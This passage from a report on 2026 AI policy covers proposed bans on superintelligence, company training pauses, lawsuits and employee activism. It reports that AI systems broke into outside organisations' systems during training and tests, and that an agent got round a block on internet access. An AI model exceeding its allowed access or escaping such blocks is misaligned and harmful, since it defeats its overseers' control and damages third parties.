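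PauseAI's 2024 proposal used the same threshold, but the EU's AI Act had already used it to decide which models need extra safety rules. ControlAI may also have influenced the bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its head, Andrea Miotti, says the group shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties, though he does not claim that Sanders used it. Sanders's office gave the summer's break-ins as the reason for the bill, but they cannot be the whole reason. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from his office, shows that he had already proposed a halt to new data centres in March "to ensure the safety of humanity". Protest may have encouraged him, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

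Two milder bills have sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act would require audits of AI companies and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its sponsors released a draft in June, before the breach, and introduced the bill in July. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Either bill could pass more easily than a ban, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government impose a limited version of the pause that PauseAI wants.

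After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that a pause and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the Democrats' agenda "on day 1". The bill was still in committee in both houses, and if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even with a Democratic majority, they would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could then veto the bill, and has said he wants to encourage superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Opponents outside government include the think tank ITIF (2026), which called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake".

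Some campaigners have gone to court instead. In November the Alliance for Secure AI and other non-profits sued several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, under California's unfair competition law and asked for a freeze on new models. A judge could order the freeze without waiting for Congress, but the plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that a law about business practices covers a danger that is mostly in the future.

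The EU does not seem to be working on a similar ban, although Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for caution with the most powerful models and announced talks with the AI laboratories. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September to discuss AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. PauseAI had asked Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping, but neither government has said that the talks are about a pause, and there is no evidence that PauseAI's appeal led to them.

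### Why the companies paused

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI paused other training and some uses of its most capable models in September, after an agent in training got round a block on internet access. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

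These pauses followed a series of break-ins by AI systems. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI's system had reached four services besides Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company. The largest San Francisco march also took place in July, so the order of events alone doesn't rule out protest as a cause of the pauses.

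The scope of the pauses is better evidence of their cause. The companies suspended the kinds of training and testing in which agents might escape, and OpenAI said in September that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. The protesters wanted developers to stop building more powerful models until they could show that such models were safe. Earlier protests had been at least as dramatic, including Guido Reichstadter's 30-day fast outside Anthropic, but no pause had followed them. The break-ins almost certainly caused the pauses. Public alarm may have made it more embarrassing for the companies to carry on, but most of that alarm came from the same break-ins.

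The company heads' calls for a general slowdown are harder to explain. Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him. Later that month, two company heads told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Their statement resembles the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race had demanded in March.

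The resemblance does not show that the marchers persuaded anyone. A company that fears its rivals has its own reason to prefer a slowdown that applies to all of them. Amodei also wrote four days after Coxon, one of his researchers, publicly resigned. The marchers may have had some influence by helping to make conditional promises a familiar idea, but the break-ins and the resignation are more likely causes. In any case, Miotti, who wants a ban, thinks that slowing down alone would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

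Trump answered on 14 September by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". At the end of the month he announced a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors but does not require any company to stop training models. Campaigners had asked for binding rules, and the accord let Trump respond to public worry without imposing any.

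### The people who build the systems

The campaign for a halt also has supporters whom politicians and companies find harder to ignore than marchers. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck all signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement against superintelligence, Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reported. So did Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, and Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces. The statement made it easier for politicians of either party to support a ban without looking eccentric, and Miotti uses it in his lobbying, but no company stopped work because of it.

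Most signatories who became famous in politics or the media had no power over the companies, but employees have some, as the dispute over Google's Project Maven showed. The drone contract became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract.

Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, explained such successes by the employees' bargaining power, meaning their ability to harm an employer that refuses to agree and to withstand the harm to themselves if no agreement is reached. AI companies depended on specialists who were hard to replace. Estimates of how many there were worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and some with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year. These specialists could also find another job easily. In a small British survey, 16% of people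 who worked in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general.

Belfield doubted that this power would last. Universities were training more specialists, and newcomers might not share the values of a small community whose members had met at the same conferences for years. Few employees belonged to a union, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking in public. Two months after their victory over Maven, Google's workers were protesting again, this time against a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine.

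The July 2026 employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", used bargaining power less forcefully than the Maven letter. Its signatories appealed to Washington instead of asking their employers to give up a project, and as far as is publicly known, they did not threaten to stop work if nothing happened. Google could drop the Maven contract and keep its main business, but OpenAI and Anthropic would lose much of theirs if they stopped training new models.

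The fight over campaign money offers better evidence of pressure from inside OpenAI. After Bores lost his primary, Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid what NDTV Profit called "massive pushback" from employees. He had given the same amount earlier in the year, so the employees may have halved his contribution. Some employees of AI companies have since gone further in public. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, the Los Angeles Times reported, and so did Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind.

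No employee seems to have said that a protest outside the office persuaded them to sign or resign. Many had worried about the danger for years, and the news covered the letter's signatories and Coxon rather than the marchers. Coxon's resignation also brought PauseAI hundreds of volunteers. As far as is known, then, insiders have mostly influenced the protesters, although the protests may have made it easier for some employees to speak.

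Employees may lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the research, because a company could then continue with fewer people. The Sanders and Casar ban on AI that builds AI would prevent this, so companies would find it harder to continue their research if their researchers refused to work.
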